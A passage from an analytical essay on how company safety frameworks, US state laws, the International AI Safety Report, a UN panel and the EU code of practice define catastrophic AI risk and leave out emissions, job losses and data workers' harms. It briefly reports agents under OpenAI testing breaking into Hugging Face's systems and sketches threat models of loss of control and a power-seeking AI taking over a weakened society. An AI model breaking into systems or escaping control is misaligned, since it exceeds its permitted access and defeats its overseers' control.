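However, AI is responsible for only part of climate change. Chin cites a report that the 200 leading digital companies produce 0.8 percent of the world's energy-related emissions. If risk rose in proportion to emissions, their share of Ord's one-in-a-thousand risk from climate change would be 0.0008 percent. That is just below the 0.001 percent per century that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest as an example of a negligible level, below which developers should bring existential risk from AI. Ord also estimates that climate change indirectly adds up to one percentage point of risk. The companies' share of that would be up to 0.008 percent, eight times the limit.

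This calculation is crude. The companies do much besides AI, AI's share of emissions is changing, and the risk would not rise in proportion to emissions, because most of the danger comes from extreme warming. But both results are more than a thousand times smaller than one in ten. If existential risk is the measure, that is a good reason to give emissions far less space than rogue AIs, though hardly a reason to omit them.

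Hendrycks and colleagues themselves never use the stakes of extinction to argue against environmental concerns. They argue instead with people who want AI as fast as possible and who say that humanity loses access to another galaxy with each year of delay. They reply that humanity could lose the whole cosmos by going extinct, so it is better to go slowly. Slower development would probably also mean fewer new data centers.

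### Who already works on what

Another argument for the selection is that an extra researcher usually achieves more on a neglected problem. Climate change has a United Nations panel and a large scientific field, and unemployment has economists, labor ministries and unions, while AI catastrophe had very little of this in 2023. People who study extinction have long complained of neglect. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* reports that Bostrom lamented how many academic papers deal with less important topics, such as dung beetles.

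Hendrycks and colleagues likewise write that very few people work on reducing AI risk. They estimate that about 2 percent of papers at the top machine learning venues are on safety. But they are comparing safety with other AI research, most of which makes models more capable. They do not claim that enough people already work on climate or labor, so anyone who defends their selection of risks because few people work on AI risk has to add that claim.

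The premise that few people work on AI catastrophe is weaker than it was. At three leading machine learning conferences, safety papers rose from 1.5 percent of accepted papers in 2023 to about 8 percent in 2026. Roughly 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Ord recounts that by early 2024, the US and the UK had founded AI safety institutes, and 28 countries and the EU had signed a declaration on AI safety. The field is still tiny compared with climate science, so if Ord's estimates are roughly right, it is probably still neglected relative to its importance.

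James Fodor disputes those estimates in *Critical review of The Precipice*, and considers the reply that the exact numbers hardly matter because AI risk is neglected. Fodor thinks they do matter, partly because Ord's main thesis, that humanity is passing through a period of uniquely high risk, requires the numbers to be high. This seems right, since having few people work on a problem lets each of them do more about it but doesn't make the problem bigger.

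The argument also assumes that the people who work on climate and labor deal with AI's effects on them. This is largely true for job displacement. It is only partly true for emissions, because climate scientists can study warming from any source but cannot work out a model's footprint if its developer keeps the figures private. It is mostly false for data workers. The largest collection of AI risk frameworks has no category for them, and US state committees also overlooked them, so their neglect is a reason to include them.

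How neglected a risk is can help a student decide what to study or a foundation decide what to fund, but it is a weaker guide to what a survey should cover. The paper is more than fifty pages long, and adding a paragraph on emissions would have taken nothing away from research on rogue AIs.

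## Company frameworks and US state laws with severity thresholds

Adding a risk to a company's safety framework or a law creates more work than adding it to a survey of AI risks, because someone must then test for the risk, report on it or hold back a model. Companies and legislators therefore set conditions that a risk must meet, and readers can check these to see exactly what excludes environmental and labor harms. The required number of deaths or dollars in damage is the most noticeable condition, but it excludes less than the conditions on how the harm comes about.

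### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tests new models for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it needs before release. The framework covers only "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose this high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

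OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which the company based partly on a framework from Meta:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of what a model can do closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the level of deaths or damage given above.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021.
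- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

Three groups of capabilities qualify under OpenAI's framework: those that help with biological and chemical weapons, those that help with cyberattacks, and those that speed up AI research ("AI self-improvement"). Each group has a "High" level, at which OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, at which it must also have them during development.

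These levels affect what companies do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, rated the model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. By then the company had paused some training and kept its largest planned run of one kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had also begun to rewrite the framework, because its models were reaching levels it had mostly imagined in 2023. The other changes it announced concerned monitoring, security and alignment.

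All five criteria apply to capabilities, so they exclude a data center's emissions and a data worker's trauma, however severe. Unemployment does come from a capability and could be severe, but OpenAI does not discuss it in the framework. OpenAI comes closest to an explanation when it discusses persuasion, which an earlier version tracked and the 2025 version dropped. It wrote that many of the problems with persuasive AI need "solutions at a systemic or societal level", and that the risks did not fit its criteria. The same could be said of unemployment, since no safeguard inside a model can replace a laid-off worker's income. The policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June has separate headings for safety, the workforce and energy.

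OpenAI is less strict about self-improvement, which it tracks even though faster AI research does not kill anyone by itself. It worries that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than its oversight can handle, with severe consequences that it admits are hard to predict. In Ord's terms, self-improvement is a risk factor. OpenAI evidently accepts an indirect path to disaster as a reason to track a risk, as long as the path starts from what a model can do.

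Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose much the same risks as OpenAI. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave almost the same figures for deaths and damage, and covered only devastation that an AI model directly causes. Later versions have concentrated on weapons, AI that automates AI research and, more recently, misaligned models. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had just dropped. None of the three companies has a category for the environment, jobs or data work.

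### What California and New York count

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the New York act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendment passed the state senate by 58 votes to 1, and Hochul signed it in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

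The amendment's text, as the New York State Senate (2026) printed it, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that meets four conditions:

1. Cause: a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model must "materially contribute" to the harm.
2. Size: the harm must be death or serious injury to "more than fifty people", or over "one billion dollars in damage to, or loss of, property".
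3. Event: the harm must arise "from a single incident".
4. Conduct: in that incident the model must give "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

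The analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly has the same wording on cause, size and the single-incident requirement. Both states also exclude some harms. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists California's exclusions as risks from information that is already public, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

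The condition on cause is broad on its own because it includes development as well as use. It could cover the electricity for a training run and perhaps the work of people who prepare the data, but the conditions on event and conduct exclude nearly all of this. A power station burning gas for a training run is not an incident, and the model is not engaging in any of the listed conduct.

New York's rules for reporting incidents show that legislators care more about the kind of event than the number of victims. The New York State Senate's text requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. Such incidents include a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even if only one person is injured. But a developer would not have to report that its electricity supply had contributed to a hundred deaths from air pollution.

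In the act's findings, legislators praise AI for its potential in wildfire prevention and climate modeling but don't mention the energy it uses. To count as a frontier model under the act, a model must be trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The amount of computing strongly affects how much electricity training takes, but legislators used it only to set which models the act covers.

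Narrow laws can be sensible. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that most state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or deceived consumers, and that the RAISE Act has a different purpose. Air quality laws require power stations to have permits whatever their electricity is used for, so a legislator could reasonably leave pollution to those laws, though they only limit the harm.

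### A lower threshold that added no environmental or labor category

OpenAI's response to these laws provides a rough test of whether environmental and labor harms are left out because of their size. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California and European Union requirements. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for the most serious risks.

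The new framework has a far lower threshold. It counts risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. If "thousands" in the older framework means at least 2,000, the number of deaths has fallen by a factor of about 40, and the financial threshold by a factor of at least 200. (OpenAI refers to fatalities where the state laws also count serious injuries, which makes its version slightly stricter.)

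OpenAI's newer document covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but no environmental or labor harms. This suggests that the older framework didn't leave those harms out simply because they were too small. OpenAI restored manipulation because it is on the EU's list of systemic risks, even though the company could not yet measure it well. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release often works better than testing a model beforehand.

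### Three harms put through the tests

Air pollution is the best test case, because researchers have estimated its death toll. Most power stations that burn gas or coal, and the diesel generators that data centers keep as backup, emit fine particles and gases that damage people's hearts and lungs. *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), by Yuelin Han and colleagues, calculated the pollution from generating the electricity US data centers are expected to use, then used a government model to estimate where it would go and how many people it would make ill. The first version projected about 1,300 premature deaths in 2030 and a public health cost that could exceed $20 billion a year. A revised version projects a cost of that size as early as 2028.

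These are projections, and the higher ones assume rapid growth. They cover all data centers, not just those used for AI, though AI accounts for much of the growth.

The table applies OpenAI's five criteria and then the four conditions in the state laws to two hypothetical cases. In the first, AI puts 5 million people out of work and each loses $60,000 in pay over a year, for a total loss of $300 billion. In the second, several hundred data workers at one contractor develop serious psychiatric illness after months of labeling violent text.

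| Condition | Pollution from data center power | Loss of 5 million jobs | Trauma among data workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: path from a capability to severe harm | No, the cause is power generation | Yes | No, the cause is the preparation of data |
| OpenAI: measurable by capability tests | No | Partly | No |
| OpenAI: severe | Nearly in one year, yes in two | Yes, if lost pay counts as damage | No, for several hundred people |
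| OpenAI: net new since 2021 | No | Probably | No |
| OpenAI: instantaneous or irremediable | No, it builds up and cleaner power exists | Probably not | No, it builds up and better conditions are feasible |
| State laws: cause | Yes | Yes | Arguably, as part of development |
| State laws: size | Yes, for all data centers together | Probably not, since wages are not property | Yes, if psychiatric illness is a serious injury |
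| State laws: single incident | No | No | No |
| State laws: listed conduct by the model | No | No | No |

Pollution easily meets the state laws' size condition, because the projected deaths are 26 times the legal threshold and recur every year. The $20 billion figure does not show that pollution also meets the dollar threshold, even though it is 20 times as large. Most of that sum is the value economists put on avoiding early deaths and illness, and the laws count only property damage or loss.

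To cover pollution, legislators would have to delete both the single-incident requirement and the list of conduct. No model gives expert help with a weapon, commits a crime or escapes control when a power station burns gas, and the resulting deaths are spread over a year and thousands of square miles. Legislators would then need to choose a period over which to count deaths and attribute a share to each developer. A developer would reach 51 deaths a year with just under 4 percent of the projected total. That share is plausible for the largest developers but not for most, and a single model would rarely account for it.

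Size is also a minor obstacle for pollution under OpenAI's criteria. 1,300 deaths a year is slightly below "thousands", and the dollar cost is well below the hundreds of billions, but two years of deaths or ten years of costs would reach those thresholds. The main obstacles are that the deaths do not come from a capability and that the harm is not new. The criterion about remedies is harder to apply. Deaths cannot be undone, but utilities can prevent more of them by switching to cleaner power, and OpenAI seems to mean this kind of remedy.

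Job losses come closest to meeting OpenAI's criteria. They result from a capability, they could be severe, and software from 2021 could not have done most of the work involved. Whether they are irremediable depends on one's view of politics. Income support and retraining are feasible because governments know how to pay for them, but governments may not do so. The state laws exclude job losses more clearly. If a company dismissed 10,000 people in one morning because of one model, that might count as a single incident, but lost wages are probably not property, and the model would have done none of the things the laws list.

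The trauma of data workers could meet the laws' condition on size if more than 50 workers had psychiatric injuries that courts accepted as serious. It fails the laws' other conditions in the same way pollution does. Thousands of grave injuries across many contractors could also be severe by OpenAI's standard, but they would still have no connection to what the finished model can do.

### Harm that accumulates without a disaster

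Both laws treat a catastrophe as an event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh disputes this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A "decisive" existential risk is an abrupt disaster, typically a superintelligent AI taking over the world. An "accumulative" risk builds over years as many smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh's scenario combines manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, distrust, economic instability and violations of rights, all of which appear in ordinary lists of AI harms.

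Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a complementary argument in more concrete terms. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, divides the argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, the harms will interact, and the result will be severe enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. The claim about interaction can be written as an inequality, for two harms A and B:

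harm from A and B together > harm from A alone + harm from B alone

Bales requires the left side to be much greater than the right. The left side could be that much greater because some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff. Covid, for example, left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Wealthy people who can buy private health care and security may see less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

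The harms can also reinforce one another. In one of Bales' examples, disinformation makes society work less well, so people lose their jobs and become alienated, and their alienation leads them to believe more disinformation.

Bales describes three ways this could end in an existential catastrophe. Power could become concentrated in very few hands and stay there. People could hand over most decisions to AI systems that compete for narrow goals and that nobody controls as a whole. Or a power-seeking AI could take over a society already too weak to resist it, which would require less capability than defeating a well-functioning one.

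If this is right, a test based on single incidents will miss some of the worst outcomes. It might catch part of the problem, because a developer can assess an incident under existing conditions. A cyberattack that would normally kill 30 people might kill 70 if hospitals had no spare beds, which would put the risk above the legal threshold. But the developer would report it as a cyberattack risk, and nobody would have to consider why the hospitals were full.

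However, the argument clearly applies to only one of the three harms in the table, unemployment. Bales mentions AI's climate impacts only to note that the list of harms omits them. They might fit the point about exhausted institutions, since floods and heat waves also use up money and staff, but someone would have to show that AI contributes enough to them to matter. The argument does not cover data workers, and it is hard to see how their trauma, however serious, would weaken a government.

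Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, and considers only how things might go wrong. The paper acknowledges that higher productivity and new kinds of work could offset job losses from AI, and that one AI disaster could lead governments to regulate and so prevent others. It identifies the larger risk and explains the mechanism, which is more than most appeals to risk factors do, but it does not estimate how much a given rise in unemployment would add to that risk.

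A definition of catastrophic risk can count accumulated harm and still exclude some harms. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define a catastrophic risk as the chance of an event "or a set of related events" that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. They list accumulative risk among five credible catastrophic risks from AI. At 1,300 deaths a year, pollution from US data centers would take about 77,000 years to reach their threshold. Their definition excludes pollution because of the size of the harm, which is much easier to defend than excluding it because the harm accumulates.

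### What a decision about one model requires

Defenders of the company frameworks can accept that harm accumulates and still keep the criteria. The frameworks are meant for deciding whether a company may release a particular model and with what safeguards. OpenAI first runs automated tests of the model, and experts examine it more closely if the results warrant it. An internal group then judges whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate, and the company's leaders accept or reject its advice. This process works only if the tests reveal something about the model that the company can act on.

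Slow social harms are a poor fit for frameworks that test a model to decide whether to release it. Testers can measure how much of an accountant's work a model does well, but job losses also depend on prices, employers, rival models and the new tasks that appear. If OpenAI withheld a model, a competitor's might replace the same accountants. Most of the harm from pollution during training has already occurred by the time a company makes the release decision. The harm from use depends on where the company buys its electricity, so a better choice of power supply would do more good than withholding the model.

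This is a good reason to keep pollution and data work out of a release test. It is a somewhat weaker reason to leave out unemployment, because OpenAI already has a second list that can include risks that are hard to measure or trace. This list, called "Research Categories", covers capabilities that could "cause or contribute to severe harm" but do not yet meet the five criteria. It includes nuclear weapons, partly because nobody can study them fully without access to classified information. If OpenAI added the ability to replace large numbers of workers, it would have to investigate the risk but would not have to block a model over it.

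Harm from weapons can't be traced perfectly to one model either. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The clause exists because the effect of withholding one model depends on which others are available, as it does with jobs.

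The defense is weaker still for the state laws because they rely mainly on disclosure. The California Legislature requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send the state's emergency office summaries of certain risk assessments. Under the New York State Senate's text, a developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses, none of which has to meet a severity threshold.

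Legislators could add the electricity used in training, the number of data workers and their pay to that report without changing the definition of catastrophic risk. Developers can meter electricity use, so it is far easier to measure than the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. Some developers would probably call the figures trade secrets. The act lets them redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they would have to describe and justify the redactions.

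## Two official documents that moved environmental harm elsewhere

Companies and state legislators left pollution and job losses out of their frameworks, mostly without discussing them. Two official documents did discuss the environment, but left it to be handled elsewhere. The International AI Safety Report, a research survey that governments requested, had a long section on environmental risks in 2025 and none in 2026. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI told developers to think about the environment, but didn't include it among the risks that every developer must assess. In both cases, part of the reasoning was that another body or law would cover what was left out. That claim is easier to check than a judgment about severity, because it depends on whether the other body or law covers the harm.

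### Eleven pages, then a footnote

Governments asked for the safety report after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. The report summarizes the evidence on general-purpose AI but does not recommend policies.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) already covered environmental harm. It warned that growing use of computing power had rapidly increased AI's energy use, and that AI might soon use more data center electricity than anything else. It noted that emissions vary with the power source, the location, and the efficiency of the building and its chips. It said only that water use might be another noteworthy risk.

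Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, was the work of 96 experts. It places its section on the environment under "systemic risks", meaning society-wide effects. The section covers energy use, emissions and gaps in the evidence. According to the table of contents, it is 11 pages long, the most for any risk, compared with 10 for loss of control and 9 for the labor market.

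In a note added just before publication, Bengio also discussed the test results OpenAI had reported for o3, a new model that solved harder problems partly by using more computing power on each one. He listed energy use, labor market effects and loss of control among the risks for which these results mattered.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February without a section on the environment. They acknowledge in a footnote that its scope is narrower than in 2025, when the report also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They also dropped the sections on market concentration and the global divide in AI research, without mentioning this in the footnote. They kept the section on the labor market and added one on human autonomy.

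The new edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio argues that rigorous analysis of these risks is especially valuable because the evidence is so uncertain. The edition also cites the Bletchley summit declaration, in which governments stressed the particular dangers of frontier AI. It is intended to complement other assessments that consider broader concerns, including those of a new United Nations panel.

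The definition explains why the report kept job losses but not environmental harm, since job losses depend on what a model can do and emissions do not. But capabilities and emissions are still connected. Bengio and colleagues report that developers still improve models partly by using more computing power, both in training and for each answer, and that they have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centers. Developing the most capable models therefore requires some of this electricity use. The 2026 edition's summary does mention energy, as a possible bottleneck for AI progress.

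Uncertainty is a weaker reason, because environmental harms are uncertain too. Developers publish few figures on energy and water, and the 2025 document had itself noted gaps in the evidence. If careful analysis helps most where the evidence is poor, there was a good case for keeping environmental harms in.

That leaves the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The passage that refers readers to the panel gives human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy as examples of broader concerns, and mentions the environment only in a footnote. The panel had also published nothing at that point. Its preliminary report, which it describes as its first output, came five months later.

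### What the UN panel has covered so far

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve independently of their governments. Bengio and Maria Ressa co-chair it. Bengio also chairs the report that dropped the environment, which should have made it easier to hand the topic to the panel that was supposed to cover it.

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) presented findings in seven domains, including one titled "Security, systems and environmental implications". The summary of that domain covers only cyberattacks, AI systems that do not behave as intended, and the weakness of current safeguards. The domain has one bullet point on the environment, in which the panel notes rising energy and water use, carbon emissions, demand for critical minerals, and electronic waste, with disproportionate effects in the global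 South. The panel adds that greater efficiency may not help if people respond by using more AI. The bullet point contains no figures, and none of the eight general findings earlier in the report is about AI's environmental footprint.

Later in the report, the panel lists the environment among the subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", citing the lack of standardized measurement and reporting across the full life cycle of AI. Eight days before the report came out, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged AI companies to disclose their environmental impact and launched a reporting initiative, according to PYMNTS's *UN Pushes for Greater Transparency on AI's Environmental Footprint* (2026). By then, a UN study had estimated that data centers used more electricity in 2025 than all but 10 countries (Wright, 2026, *UN chief urges AI firms to 'come clean' over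 environmental footprint*).

The panel says much more about jobs, which take up a large part of the domain on the economy. It reports that in the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 percent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. It also warns about "AI washing", which here means companies blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

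The forecasts it collects vary even more. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. Once AI does more than about 80 percent of tasks, workers' share of income drops from around 60 percent toward zero. The panel does not endorse this scenario and points out that economies have created new kinds of work before. It thinks the main open question is who receives the gains.

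The panel's report mentions data workers only in the phrase "data collection and annotation", which it lists as a stage of the global AI supply chain between chip manufacturing and model training. The panel recommends further investigation of the whole chain. It does not discuss who does this work, what they earn or what they have to look at, although elsewhere it calls for jobs with fair pay and autonomy.

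| Subject | Safety report, 2025 | Safety report, 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, emissions and water | Own section, 11 pages | No section | One bullet point and an entry under evidence gaps |
| Jobs | Own section, 9 pages | Own section, 5 pages | Large part of one domain |
| Data workers | No section | No section | One phrase |
| Bias and privacy | Own sections | No sections | Several findings on human rights |

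The handover worked reasonably well for bias and privacy, which the panel discusses at some length as human rights issues, but it did not work for the environment. Jobs, which the safety report had kept, now have two official assessments.

This may change. The panel describes its report as preliminary and says it covers only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks. It plans shorter briefs on particular subjects, and its list of examples starts with AI and the environment. But the first brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was about AI agents that had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face during testing by OpenAI. That was a reasonable choice for September 2026, since the incident had happened that summer. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's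 *Preliminary Report*. If the panel leaves the environment until then, governments will have gone 28 months without a full official survey of the subject from either group.

### How EU law separates energy from risk

The EU's AI Act covers energy and catastrophe under different rules. Companies that put general-purpose models on the market must keep technical documentation on each model, including its known or estimated energy consumption, which they may work out from the computing power used. Companies with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks".

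The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice, takes three essential conditions for a systemic risk from the Act:

1. The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because of their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
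3. It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that build products on it and their customers.

The second condition is broad enough for almost any large harm, including pollution and unemployment. The first does most of the excluding.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the advanced class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in New York's law.

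The code of practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months. The chapter on safety and security covers systemic risks. A separate chapter on transparency includes a standard documentation form with a field for the energy used in training. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for the completed form, but providers do not have to publish it.

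### From six required risks to four

The drafters never put the environment or the economy on the list of risks that every provider of an advanced model must assess. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a comment on the first draft, describes six categories: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, the use of AI to automate research, and large-scale discrimination. Discrimination stayed on the list in the second draft, in December 2024, but the third draft, in March 2025, moved it to an appendix of other risks for "potential consideration". The final text of July 2025 requires every provider to assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

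The final text is somewhat firmer about other risks. A provider must also list further risks that could come from its model, and in doing so it "will draw upon" examples that include the environment, economic security, privacy and animal welfare. It then uses the conditions in the Act to decide which of these risks are systemic. It may conclude that environmental risks are not, but it must describe in a report to the AI Office how it reached its conclusions.

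Emissions would probably fail this check, because they are not specific to high-impact capabilities. The environmental risks that could pass include a model helping someone make a toxic chemical, or a model that runs a chemical plant causing a spill. The drafters seem to have had such cases in mind. Their list of possible sources of risk includes the ability to control physical systems and the vulnerability of the ecological environment a model might affect, but not the electricity used to run the model.

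Job displacement should qualify as a systemic risk because it depends on capabilities, would affect the whole EU market, and spreads as businesses build a model into their products. It also grows as models become more capable and reach more users, can set off other problems, and may be hard to reverse, all of which the code describes as typical of such risks. The closest example in the code is "economic security", which does not mention employment, but providers are supposed to use the examples as a starting point.

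The code allows for the difficulty of measuring such a risk. For the four required risks, providers must define measurable levels based on what a model can do, but they may use different criteria for any other systemic risk if such levels are unsuitable. A provider that follows this process conscientiously would therefore struggle to justify leaving mass unemployment off its list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* nevertheless covers only the four required risks.

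The incident rules do cover serious harm to the environment. A provider that learns its model directly or indirectly led to such harm must send the AI Office a first report within 15 days. The same deadline applies to serious harm to property or to someone's physical or mental health, while the deadline for a death is 10 days. The rules set no minimum number of victims, unlike California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk.

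Ordinary emissions would still be hard to report. The provider must give the incident's start and end dates and describe the model outputs that led to it, but no such outputs lead to a year of emissions from burning gas. A chemical spill would easily fit these requirements. The trauma of a data worker who became seriously ill from rating a model's violent text might also fit, because the model's outputs would have caused the illness, though the drafters probably did not intend this.

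### The dispute over capabilities

The chairs who led the drafting defend the narrow scope by citing the wording of the Act. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's chapter, they call the link to the most advanced capabilities the core component of the Act's definition. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. Because hundreds of models may soon exceed the computing threshold, they want the Commission to clarify that the chapter's duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

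CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter about the third draft from the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe and 15 other organizations and individuals, sets out two further arguments for the draft in order to reject them. The first is that companies can comply more easily if the code resembles their existing safety frameworks. This helps to explain why the four required risks are so similar to the ones OpenAI and Google DeepMind had chosen for themselves. The second is that some risks depend on how a model is used, so the businesses that build products on it are better placed to deal with them.

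The second argument may be right for some forms of bias, but it doesn't hold for the environmental footprint of training or for data work. A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model can test whether the chatbot treats customers fairly. It can't find out how much electricity the training took or what the annotators earned, because only the developer and its contractors know.

CDT and the other signatories answer that the chairs misread the Act by tying systemic risk to capabilities. They point out that a model can fall under the rules because its impact is equivalent to that of the most capable models, and that the legislators who negotiated the Act wanted no further narrowing. But the first point concerns only which models the rules cover. Providers of covered models must still assess systemic risks, which the Act defines as specific to high-impact capabilities. On the text alone,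 the chairs' reading seems more convincing. If the signatories' reading had prevailed, and wide reach or foreseeable harm to public health had been enough for a risk to count, pollution from data centers would have had a much stronger case for inclusion.

The letter is about fundamental rights, images of child sexual abuse, and intimate images made or shared without consent. It does not mention the environment, jobs or data workers, even though one of the signatories is the European Writers' Council, whose members have obvious reasons to worry about AI's effect on their income. Its general complaints would also apply to these harms. For example, the signatories warn that outside evaluators would examine only the risks that a provider had selected.

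Hugging Face had a different objection to the first draft. It thought most of the six categories were too remote or speculative, and that the drafters had taken them from the largest developers because those companies would accept them. It wanted more attention to accidents from the careless use of AI on a huge scale, such as faulty AI-written code that causes a worldwide computer outage. Its alternative list covers failures in critical settings, the security of personal data, and abuse by hackers, but it also omits energy use and unemployment.

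Later events undermined part of this criticism. In December 2024 Hugging Face called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the UN panel treated the incident as evidence that loss of control is a real concern. The list of required risks could be too narrow even if every risk on it was realistic, so the criticism would have been stronger without dismissing loss of control as speculative.

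Neither of these protests called for the drafters to do more about the environment or labor. Other groups may have done so during the nine months of consultation, but the drafters were under less pressure on these harms than on discrimination or child protection. The rights groups got part of what they wanted in the final text, because providers now have to draw on a list that includes non-discrimination, privacy and abusive images. That list also includes the environment and economic security.

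CDT and the other signatories also cited the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report as evidence of an international consensus that harms such as bias and abusive images are well established. A year later, Bengio and colleagues dropped their section on bias and limited the report to risks at the frontier of capabilities. The signatories had called a similar test a flawed reading of the Act.

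### What the recipients can require

Whether it matters that a harm has moved depends on what the recipient can do about it.

| Recipient | What it covers | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Jobs in some detail, the environment briefly | Nothing, since it reports evidence and does not prescribe policy |
| UN reporting initiative | Environmental footprint | Nothing, since Guterres can only urge companies to disclose |
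| AI Act documentation | Energy use of a model | A figure for regulators, on request |
| Further risks in the EU code | Environment and economic security, among others | That a provider consider them and describe its process |
| Incident reports in the EU code | Serious environmental harm that a model led to | A first report within 15 days |

The UN panel gives governments less information about how much energy and water AI uses, and how good the estimates are, than the safety report's 2025 edition did. Moving the subject to the panel did not weaken legal protection for the environment, because the safety report had no legal power over companies.

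In the EU, the rules on systemic risk have much more force than the documentation duty. If a provider finds a systemic risk unacceptable, it must not put the model on the market until it has reduced the risk. Under the documentation duty, a provider that used ten times as much electricity as its rivals would comply just by recording the figure. Energy use probably still fits better under documentation, for the same reasons that pollution fits poorly into a company's release test. The most obvious gap at present is a lack of reliable figures, and this duty could provide them.

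The UN panel says that standardized reporting is missing. EU law entitles a regulator to collect some of the relevant numbers, but in confidence, so the documentation will fill the gap only if people outside the AI Office can see the figures. The Commission could publish totals for all providers together, which would reveal little about any one company's methods. Water, minerals and electronic waste would still be missing, because the documentation covers only energy. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires larger data centers to report their water use too, but it applies only to centers in the EU, and the figures are for whole buildings, so nobody can use them to work out a particular model's footprint.

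The drafters also rely on other laws in general terms, stating that the chapter is part of a wider body of EU law that complements it. This is a fair point for pollution and working conditions inside the EU, which has long regulated both. It is much less convincing for a model sold in Paris but trained in Texas with the help of annotators in Kenya.

The code's examples of safety measures include filtering harmful material out of the training data and fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests. Both often depend on annotators and other data workers, but the code does not cover who they are or how their employers treat them, nor does it refer these issues elsewhere.

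## 272 experts rate environmental harm and unemployment as possible catastrophes

Neither the safety report nor the EU's code estimated how likely environmental harm or mass unemployment was to become a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts for such estimates. In results published in June 2026, the experts rated both risks about as likely to become catastrophic as AI-enabled weapons. This is weaker evidence than it seems for including both risks in catastrophe-focused schemes, because much of it depends on a financial threshold that is easy to reach.

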